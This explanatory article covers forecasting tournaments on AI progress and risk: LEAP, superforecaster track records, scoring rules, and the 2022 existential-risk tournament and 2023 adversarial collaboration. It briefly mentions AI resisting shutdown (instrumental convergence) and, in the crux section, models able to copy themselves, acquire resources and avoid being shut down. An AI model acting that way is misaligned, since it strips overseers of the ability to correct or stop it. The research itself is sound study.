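# Joint forecasts of AI progress by professional forecasters, technology-company experts and the public

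## Who makes these forecasts and how they are scored

Joint forecasts of AI progress are surveys and tournaments in which organisers ask the same questions of people with proven forecasting records, experts on AI and its effects, and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, has run several since 2022. Participants give numerical answers under rules the organisers set beforehand, so that anyone can later compare the answers with one another and with what happened.

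In the summer of 2025, for example, the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked what percentage of ride-hailing trips in the United States autonomous vehicles would provide in 2030. Vehicles counted only if they were "Level 4" or above, which means they need no human help while the automated system is on, though they may work only in certain places or conditions. Waymo was then the only company offering such rides, and the organisers estimated the starting share at 0.27%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers below. The last column is calculated from those answers and shows the yearly growth needed to get from 0.27% to each group's median in six years.

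| Group | Median forecast for 2030 | Middle half of the group's answers | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 10% to 40% | ×2.05 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 3% to 25% | ×1.76 |
| Public | 12% | 5% to 29% | ×1.88 |

The median expert expected a share two and a half times as large as the median superforecaster did. Yet all the groups expected growth close to doubling every year, and a modest difference in the growth rate, compounded six times, explains the whole gap. The groups' answers also overlap a good deal, with a quarter of the superforecasters answering 25% or more, above the median expert's answer.

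Participants explain their forecasts in writing, which helps show where they disagree. Experts with high forecasts pointed to Waymo's record of more than doubling each year. Those with low forecasts recalled broken promises about self-driving cars and argued that each new city requires its own slow work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of the LEAP report, assumed a doubling every year, which gives 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. His 2030 figure is much closer to the median expert's than to that of his fellow superforecasters. But the experts' median for 2027 was 7.3%, more than three times his, and he attributed the difference to regulation and the physical work of expanding from city to city.

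### Superforecasters

A superforecaster is someone who ranked among the most accurate participants in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. The name comes from a contest that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of events, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill someone that year. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and each year named the most accurate 2% superforecasters. Good Judgment Inc., the company that now keeps the list of superforecasters, has since added strong performers from its public forecasting site.

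Among thousands of volunteers, some will rank at the top by luck, so skill is better judged by whether they stay there. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, compared with about 2% expected from luck alone. Across all the volunteers, accuracy in one year correlated with accuracy in the next at 0.65. However, the project put superforecasters in teams together after naming them, and teams in the tournament did better than individuals, so teamwork may explain some of their continued success.

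Whether this skill carries over to AI is much less certain. It may, because the tournament's questions ranged widely and people who did well on some kinds tended to do well on others. The habits that went with accuracy (starting from how often similar things have happened, revising in small steps) are also not specific to foreign affairs. But *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) reports that the tournament's forecasts covered periods of a few weeks to several months, while the taxi question covers more than five years and other LEAP questions run to 2040. Kokotajlo notes that geopolitical events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead and much harder to predict five or ten years ahead, and that past cases may be a poor guide to some questions about advanced AI.

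Long-range technology forecasts have a mixed record. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites an earlier assessment in which 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer ones. It also cites a review of predictions made in 1967 about the year 2000. About 80% of the predictions on computers and communications proved correct, compared with fewer than half of those in other fields. Computing may be easier to forecast than most fields, though one set of predictions is weak evidence for that.

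The evidence that superforecasters beat experts is weaker than many people believe. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review of the studies, reports high confidence that skilled forecasters beat the public but found surprisingly few direct comparisons with experts. Only one compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better. The best-known claim, that superforecasters outdid intelligence analysts by 30%, comes from a comparison that did not test superforecasters alone. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, both of Good Judgment, explain that the Good Judgment Project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' internal prediction market over 139 questions. That method used an algorithm to weight and combine forecasts from both superforecasters and ordinary volunteers, so the result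 doesn't show how much of the gain came from better forecasters and how much from a better way of combining forecasts. The review also suggests, with only 40% confidence, that expertise may matter more in machine learning than in other fields.

### Experts, the public and people inside AI companies

The experts in these exercises are invited computer scientists, economists, AI-industry employees and AI-policy researchers. The mix varies between exercises, and an expert on labour markets is not a specialist in training language models. The members of the public are usually paid online participants, whose answers the organisers may reweight to match the national population.

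Forecasts from frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), come from two groups. Some employees, referred to here as company staff, answer surveys, usually anonymously. Company leaders, meaning chief executives and founders, make predictions publicly under their own names, often without resolution rules. Because leaders make these public statements while running a company, their predictions should not be pooled with those of staff.

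Insiders are worth asking because they see unreleased models and half-finished results months before anyone else. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) judge that the companies are best placed to track how far AI is automating AI research. They consider this the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains. Outsiders would have to infer the extent of this automation from indirect signs.

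Mayland's other worked example is a LEAP question about the probability that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics. He forecast 40% by 2030, while the medians for experts and superforecasters were both near 20%. He said the biggest single influence on his forecast was a statement in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, that the company might be about a year and a half from solving one. Mayland could not check this claim, so he had to judge how credible Hassabis was.

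Forecasts by technology-company experts call for some caution. A company that is raising money or recruiting gains when people believe progress will be fast, and its employees often hold shares. Selection probably matters as much, because people who expect powerful AI soon have more reason to take these jobs. Agreement among colleagues is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Not all the incentives favour bold forecasts. Sarma and colleagues warn that companies may be reluctant to share what they measure, out of concern about competitors, regulation and reputation, and they recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. These concerns don't show that company experts are wrong, but they are a reason to report their forecasts separately and score them like everyone else's.

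### Fixing what the question means

A forecast can be scored only if everyone agrees what would count as right. Resolution criteria are the rules, fixed in advance, for settling a question. For the taxi question, LEAP named the source (credible reports, such as the financial reports of the larger ride-hailing companies), a cut-off date for the data and, as a fallback, at least three specialists from outside the panel. Without such rules, as Mayland put it, a hundred people may forecast a hundred different questions. LEAP had to drop a question on AI in school lessons because participants had read it in opposing ways.

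The detailed rules for settling a question can also largely determine the forecast. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the Millennium prizes, recognises a solution only after it has been published, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it. Mayland therefore gave 2% for 2027, almost regardless of how good AI might be at mathematics by then.

Some questions are settled by the panelists' opinions because there is no outside measurement to use. For instance, LEAP asked what share of its own panelists would say at the end of 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. Participants answering this question are forecasting other people's opinions, so their forecasts can be correct even if the panel is wrong about AI progress.

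The answers come in two main forms. Participants give a probability for an event that either happens or does not. For a quantity, they give a quantile forecast, usually the values they expect the outcome to fall below with 25%, 50% and 75% probability. On the taxi question, the median expert's three values were 8%, 20% and 35%. A person who gives 35% as the 75th percentile thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the true share will be higher.

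### Why the median of a crowd does well

Most results in these exercises are medians, with half the group's answers above and half below. The median is always at least as close to the truth as half of those answers. If the outcome is higher than the median, everyone who answered below the median missed by more, and the reverse is true if the outcome is lower.

Whether the median is more accurate than most individual forecasts depends on the true value. If 22% of trips in 2030 turn out to be self-driving, the experts' median of 20% is two points off, and only people who answered between 20% and 24% did at least as well. If the share is 60%, the median is closer than every answer below it but further off than the answers above it. Crowds do well when individual errors fall on both sides of the truth, which is more likely when people draw on different information.

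If N unbiased forecasters each have a typical error of s, and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is r, the typical error of their average is s × √(r + (1 − r)/N). A median behaves much like an average here. With 60 forecasters, the typical error is 0.13s if their errors are independent and 0.71s if the correlation is 0.5. In the second case, adding thousands more forecasters would hardly reduce it.

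Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that the usual argument for relying on crowds assumes independent and unbiased judgments, but they add that a simple median performs quite well across many settings. Judgments can be less independent when forecasters read the same sources. Mayland used an analysis by the bank Goldman Sachs for his taxi forecast. The bank's *Autonomous vehicle market forecast to grow ridesharing presence* projects that self-driving cars will take about 8% of the US rideshare market in 2030, which is also the superforecasters' median. The match may be a coincidence, but if many superforecasters started from that projection, their 60 or so answers contain far fewer than 60 independent judgments.

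### Scoring by hand

LEAP scores probabilities with the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Suppose one person gives an event a 20% chance, another gives it 60%, and it happens:

- 20% forecast: (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64
- 60% forecast: (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16

Had the event not happened, the scores would have been 0.04 and 0.36. (Brier's original version adds up the squared distances for both outcomes, which doubles these figures; the published scores from the Good Judgment tournament use that scale.)

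The squaring makes this a proper scoring rule, which means people do best on average by reporting what they believe. If someone thinks an event is 60% likely, reporting 60% gives an expected score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Exaggerating to 90% gives 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, which is worse. But if only the best scores win money, a forecaster may be more likely to win by gambling on extreme answers, a problem that Murphy and colleagues acknowledge.

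Quantile forecasts need a different formula, because a 75th percentile should be higher than the outcome three times in four. The loss is the size of the miss multiplied by a weight, which for a 75th percentile is 0.75 when the outcome is above the forecast and 0.25 when it is below. If a forecaster gives 40 as the 75th percentile for a test score and the outcome is 94, the miss is 54 points and the loss is 0.75 × 54 = 40.5. If the outcome is 10, the miss is 30 points and the loss is 0.25 × 30 = 7.5. Raising the forecast by a point lowers the loss by 0.75 if the outcome is above it and raises the loss by 0.25 if the outcome is below. These effects balance on average when the forecaster sees a one in four chance of a higher outcome, so forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the 75th percentile they actually believe.

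A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. Judging forecasters therefore takes many questions. AI questions provide fewer independent tests than their number suggests, because if AI progresses unexpectedly fast or slowly overall, dozens of forecasts can be wrong in the same direction.

### Three measures of AI capability

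Several forecasts concern scores on technical tests. One of these tests, FrontierMath, is a set of hundreds of original, unpublished mathematics problems that typically take specialists hours or days to solve. The problems are written so that a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. The research group Epoch AI runs the test and reports the percentage of problems a model solves. LEAP's main FrontierMath question covers the first three tiers of difficulty, but not the harder fourth tier. In a contest Epoch AI held at MIT, teams of strong mathematics undergraduates and subject specialists had four and a half hours and internet access, and averaged 19% on a sample of these problems.

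LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming with problems from competitions such as the International Olympiad in Informatics. A model has to write a program that passes the problem's test cases. The benchmark sorts problems by how hard human competitors find them, and its developers keep adding new ones, which makes it less likely that the solutions were in a model's training data.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert would need for it, as one of its researchers explains in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the expert's time, that it completes with a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The model itself may finish in minutes. The same model has a longer horizon at 50% than at 80%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's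 *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, and on 8 May METR added a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that the 50% horizon doubled roughly every three and a half months during 2025. It then jumped at the start of 2026, though the measurement behind that jump was unreliable.

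## The 2022 tournament on existential risk and its score in 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts estimated the chances that threats such as AI and nuclear war would kill much or all of humanity by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also answered shorter-range questions, including how well AI models would do on particular tests. Forecasting closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

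### How the tournament worked

Ezra Karger, an economist and a research director at the institute, planned the tournament with the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research led to the Good Judgment Project. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger said they had found no systematic survey of how likely people thought existential disasters were. The most cited figures came from one philosopher, Toby Ord, in his book *The Precipice*.

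Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up either of superforecasters or of experts from all the fields, and revised their answers. Next, the organisers merged the superforecaster teams with the expert teams. In the fourth and last stage, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. The organisers asked for reasons as well as numbers throughout, and participants wrote more than five million words.

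It is hard to pay people for accuracy on questions that won't be resolved until 2100. For questions due by 2024 or 2030, the organisers set money aside for bonuses under a proper scoring rule. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predict what the superforecasters and the experts will answer, and earn more the closer they come. Karger and colleagues had tried this method on 1,500 members of the public, using questions whose answers soon became known. People who had to predict superforecasters' answers did about as well as people who were paid for accuracy itself, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. This result is encouraging, but it comes from short-run questions. For the long-run risks, the institute mostly publishes participants' own stated beliefs, which had no effect on their pay.

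Persuasion had its own rewards. Teammates voted for the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

Published accounts disagree about the sizes of the two groups. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The institute's full report on the tournament gives 80 experts: 32 in AI, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk, 9 in climate and 15 who study long-run risks in general. That leaves 89 superforecasters among the 169 participants. The report's figures are correct, because the data in Hadshar's companion post on AI risk include answers from 88 superforecasters, which is more than 80.

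Research assistants chose the experts from about 500 volunteers, picking those with the most relevant backgrounds, so Karger calls the group a convenience sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement with a long-standing concern about AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This probably raised the experts' risk estimates, though other selection effects may have lowered them. Karger suggested that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend months forecasting them. Three superforecasters declined because they thought the risks too small to be interesting, which would have raised the average among the rest. The published medians for AI experts combine researchers from industry and universities, so the XPT gives no separate forecast for company staff.

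### What the two groups forecast

The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. For a catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 20% and 9%. The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median for extinction was 5%, but this changed greatly when the researchers asked in a different way.

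The groups disagreed most about AI. The table gives Hadshar's figures for the AI experts and the superforecasters, and the last column is calculated from them. The XPT counted a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction.

| Event caused by AI | By | AI experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 |
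| Extinction | 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 |
| Extinction | 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Catastrophe | 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% | 35 |
| Catastrophe | 2050 | 5% | 0.73% | 7 |
| Catastrophe | 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |

As the forecast date moves later, the ratio between the groups' probabilities shrinks, but the gap in percentage points grows. The shrinking ratio suggests that the groups disagreed partly about how soon AI could become dangerous, though the 2030 ratios deserve little weight because few people can tell a chance of one in a million from one in ten million. The ratio matters to someone multiplying the probability by the damage a disaster would do, while the level matters to someone who wants the risk below 5%.

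Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes outside human control, such as an asteroid, at about 0.004%, so the experts were not more pessimistic about every risk. Scientists can use past impacts to estimate how often large asteroids strike, but they have no comparable record for AI. However, participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear weapons and pandemics. Karger thinks this partly reflects a general belief about how fragile the world is, which would affect estimates of any risk that lacks a historical record.

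The groups were closer on AI timelines. XPT participants forecast when a single AI system would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. The median superforecaster expected this in 2060, with a 90% range of 2035 to 2120. The median AI expert expected it in 2046, with a range of 2029 to 2100.

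Participants also forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 75% by 2100, and AI experts gave 9%, 46% and 87% for the same years.

Only nine AI experts answered the question about dates, and only five answered the one about Bostrom. Another question shows how much such small samples can matter. The XPT asked for the chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. The five AI experts who answered gave a median of 25%, compared with just under 3% for superforecasters. Karger cited this as one of the strongest disagreements in the tournament apart from the risks themselves. But in a survey after the tournament, 23 AI experts gave a median of 5%, while superforecasters gave 3%. The survey was unpaid and involved no discussion, so the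 two results are not strictly comparable, but most of the apparent gap between the groups may have come from a few people.

The same survey gives reason to doubt that anyone's forecasts were settled. Superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, although they had given a higher chance that Bostrom would affirm its existence by 2050. The definitions differed, because the survey asked about AI cheap enough to replace human labour entirely. They also gave a 3.8% chance of growth above 15% by 2070, but only a 3% chance by 2100. The later figure should not be lower, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100.

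Different AGI timelines explain only a small part of the disagreement about extinction. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because only some participants answered the survey.) The ratio between the two medians fell only from about nine to six, whereas most of the gap should have closed if the date of AGI had been the main source of disagreement.

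In their written arguments, participants with low estimates said that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, since millions of people live in remote places, and that people would defend themselves, regulate AI and keep it away from critical systems. Those with high estimates replied that an AI would have many possible methods, including engineered pathogens, and might need to succeed only once. They also expected companies and governments to hand over critical systems to AI for efficiency. Much of this disagreement is about how institutions will behave, and knowing more about AI models doesn't obviously help to settle it.

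The two groups still had similar priorities. When the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both gave AI the largest share.

### Why months of argument changed so little

Between the first stage and the last, the AI experts' median forecast for the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6 only because the experts lowered their forecasts, and their final median was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

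Even this change may not have been caused by persuasion. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that news at the time, such as growing attention to AI safety, might have reassured the experts. The change is statistically significant by the usual test only if the forecasts are independent, and they were not, because participants had spent months arguing in teams. The organisers saw very little convergence on most other questions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views.

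Superforecasters' dates for advanced AI moved closer together during the tournament, with the standard deviation falling by 38%, while the standard deviation among AI experts rose by 35%. With nine experts, one person's change of mind could account for that rise. The fall among superforecasters is harder to dismiss. They may have learned from one another or drifted towards a group view.

One explanation for the lack of agreement is that the quality of the debate varied widely. Karger, who followed the discussions as they happened, saw some participants revise their forecasts after someone pointed out a forgotten fact. In other discussions, an expert would cite Ord's estimate, a superforecaster would dismiss it as one philosopher's opinion, and they would make no progress.

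The format probably made this worse. Participants argued through written comments on a website, without calls or a moderator to identify where they disagreed. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies from mostly anonymous teammates. Another wrote that effort had already faded by the time superforecasters and experts met. 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out. Karger accepts that the dropouts make changes of opinion hard to measure, but doubts that they distorted the final medians much, because the people who left seemed unlikely to have changed their minds.

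Low effort probably does not fully explain the disagreement, because a later project in which sceptical and worried forecasters discussed AI for much longer also ended with little agreement. Karger's main conclusion was that people held their beliefs strongly and did not find the other side's arguments persuasive. The incentives may also have contributed, since participants could earn a prize for persuading others but lost nothing by sticking to their own estimates for 2100.

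Reciprocal scoring, which measures how well participants predict other people's answers, gives only limited evidence before 2100 about which group's forecasts are more accurate. In both groups, the participants who scored best gave lower risks. Among AI experts, the top fifth had a median of 0.24% for AI-caused extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole, but that top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. As Hadshar points out, superforecasters are a small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may know one another's opinions without knowing more about the future.

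### The score in 2025

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. They covered AI, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons. In September 2025 the institute published the scores, which it summarises in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

Superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would be at about the 3rd percentile in a normal distribution.

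Participants forecast more accurately than the public, but individually they did no better than a formula that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend. These formulas were hard to beat because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, much more than the difference between experts and superforecasters. Even so, there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula, and no evidence that it beat the trend formula.

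The results were different for the AI questions. The institute compared the forecasts with four results: scores on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension on long passages), and the date AI systems achieved a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad (July 2025). The table shows the probability each group had given to each result.

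| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress on all four questions, the superforecasters by more than the experts. The experts' advantage was modest, however. On the Olympiad question, their forecast of 8.6% scored 0.84 on the Brier scale, where 1 is the worst possible score, and the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% scored 0.95. An uninformed guess of 50% would have scored 0.25.

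One likely reason for the error is that participants did not foresee how much companies would spend. Expecting budgets to grow slowly would lead them to expect test scores to rise slowly too. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* gives superforecasters' forecast for the cost of the largest AI training run as $35 million, and that of experts of all kinds as $60 million. In 2024 Karger expected both figures to prove too low. Superforecasters also expected this spending to grow by only 6% to 11% a year, and experts by 6% to 20%, while Epoch AI put the growth at 34% to 91%.

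Any advantage experts had over superforecasters on AI must have been offset elsewhere, and their forecasts were less accurate on two climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Experts expected faster technological change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate, so their forecasts were more accurate only when progress was fast.

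This makes the AI results harder to interpret. The AI experts may have known something about language models that superforecasters did not, or people who choose to work on a technology may generally expect a lot from it, and in AI they happened to be right. Four AI results are too few to tell which explanation is right. Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026 provide a better test.

### Does short-run accuracy favour either view of the risk?

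The tournament's organisers hoped to use short-run questions to help judge whose long-run estimates deserve more trust. If the most accurate participants on the short-run questions also gave low risks for 2100, that would be some reason to believe the low figures. The institute divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared each group's median estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and each risk estimate were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

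This result supports neither side, and the test had little chance of finding a modest relationship even if one exists. The first reason is that errors on different questions, especially those about AI, tend to be correlated. If the errors on any two questions have a correlation of r, then k questions provide about as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones. For 38 questions, that is about eight if r is 0.1 and about three if r is 0.3. The real correlation is unknown and surely varies between pairs of questions.

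With so few independent tests, luck accounts for much of the difference between participants' scores, which hides any true relationship between skill and beliefs about risk. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting skill. If that share were a fifth and the true correlation were 0.3, the observed correlation would be about 0.3 × √0.2 = 0.13. Even with all 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. Recruiting more people would help less than this threshold suggests, because they would all face the same 38 outcomes.

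A second difficulty would remain even with hundreds of questions. The organisers compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found that their short-run forecasts hardly differed. If both groups expect much the same from the next few years, scoring those forecasts cannot show which group is right about 2100. Karger anticipated this in 2024, predicting that the scores would give a muddled picture.

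The next large set of questions resolves in 2030, including whether Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts gave it 9%. Because both groups thought a no was much more likely, that result would barely distinguish them, but a yes would count heavily against the superforecasters' timelines.

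## An attempt to find the source of disagreement over AI risk

Participants in the XPT disagreed widely about AI, and its organisers had several possible explanations. The superforecasters might not have absorbed the arguments for AI risk, the teams might not have debated enough, or the two sides might have expected different things from the next few years. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested these explanations in an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work out together what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

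### Two groups chosen because they disagreed

The organisers recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in the XPT, and had stood out for arguing well and working well with others. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and general researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected each to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended or approved these participants. The published results use aliases and do not show whether any participants were company staff.

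The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic worked on it for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics read essays making the case for worry and questioned outside specialists, including one from Google DeepMind. Both groups argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would substantially change their minds. Moderators joined about 35 of these calls. The XPT, by contrast, had relied on written comments.

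The participants forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below a million or world output stayed below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

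After two months, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower forecast than the least worried member of the concerned group. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because of the policy response to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were paying more attention to the risks. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typo.

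### They understood each other and still disagreed

In a final survey, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics' own arguments closely matched the concerned group's summary of them: extinction would need many things to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, and the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. The sceptics could also explain why the others worried, citing rapid progress, the difficulty of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, and commercial pressure to be careless. They also described instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and resist being shut down.

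Misunderstanding is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence for this moderate in one part of their report and strong in another, and "moderate" seems right. They compared the summaries themselves rather than asking participants whether the other side had understood them, and some participants said unprompted that it had not. The concerned group also spent less than half as much time on the project as the sceptics. But the sceptics were the ones suspected of not having heard the arguments, and 80 hours gave them plenty of time to hear them.

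### How the study measured a crux

If the groups disagreed mainly about the next few years, learning what happened by 2030 should narrow their disagreement. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of them and about an hour each on four, some of which repeated earlier questions. For each, they estimated the chance that the answer would be yes and the risk of catastrophe if it was.

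The best crux for reducing disagreement concerned the evaluator METR. It asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a test. One concerned participant, under the alias Yael, put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9% and the chance of a yes at 31.5%. A yes would raise Yael's risk estimate to 30.5%. The estimate after a no then has to be 19.4%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, must average out to the current one:

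0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% = 22.9%

The expected rise and the expected fall always cancel, so a measure of how useful the question is must count the size of each change and ignore its direction. If p is the old probability and q the new one, the study's measure of the change is:

D = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The value of information is the average of D over the two answers, weighted by their probabilities. For Yael, using logarithms to base 10, D is 0.0066 after a yes and 0.0016 after a no, so the value of information is 0.315 × 0.0066 + 0.685 × 0.0016 = 0.0032. If Yael could find out for certain whether the catastrophe would happen, the value would be 0.234. The METR question therefore provides about 1.35% of the maximum, which is also the median percentage for the concerned group. Dividing by the maximum makes the groups easier to compare, since someone who initially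 gives the catastrophe a 0.1% chance expects to learn very little from any question.

A second measure, the value of discrimination, shows how much an answer would narrow the gap between two people. A sceptic with the alias Blake put the risk at 0.2%, and either answer would barely change that. The gap between Blake and Yael was 22.7 percentage points. It would grow to about 30 after a yes and shrink to about 19 after a no. The researchers combined the pair's forecasts into a 22% chance of a yes, which gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the study's logarithmic scale, the question removes 5.35% of the disagreement. (The report's figure of 1.2 points seems to come from applying that percentage to the original gap.)

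Even this small gain depends on whose probabilities one uses. By Yael's own forecasts, the expected change in Yael's estimate is zero. The gap shrinks on average only because Blake thought a yes was less likely than Yael did, which lowered the combined probability of a yes. The groups would move closer mainly if the dangerous abilities had not appeared by 2030 and the concerned group became slightly less worried.

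### Different expectations for 2030 explain little

The table gives each group's median answers to six of the questions. For comparison, the groups' median estimates of the risk of catastrophe were 25% and 0.1% at the start.

| Question, to be settled by 2030 | Chance of yes: concerned | Chance of yes: sceptics | Risk if yes: concerned | Risk if yes: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the abilities described above | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
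| Three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| AI solves one of a set of famous open mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.1% |

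The groups expected different things by 2030, most obviously on the METR question. But even if METR announced that the answer was yes, the median sceptic's forecast would move to 1% and the median concerned participant's would stay at 25%. The concerned group disagreed about what such a finding would mean. Some thought it would show that dangerous AI was closer, while others would be reassured that evaluators had caught it in time.

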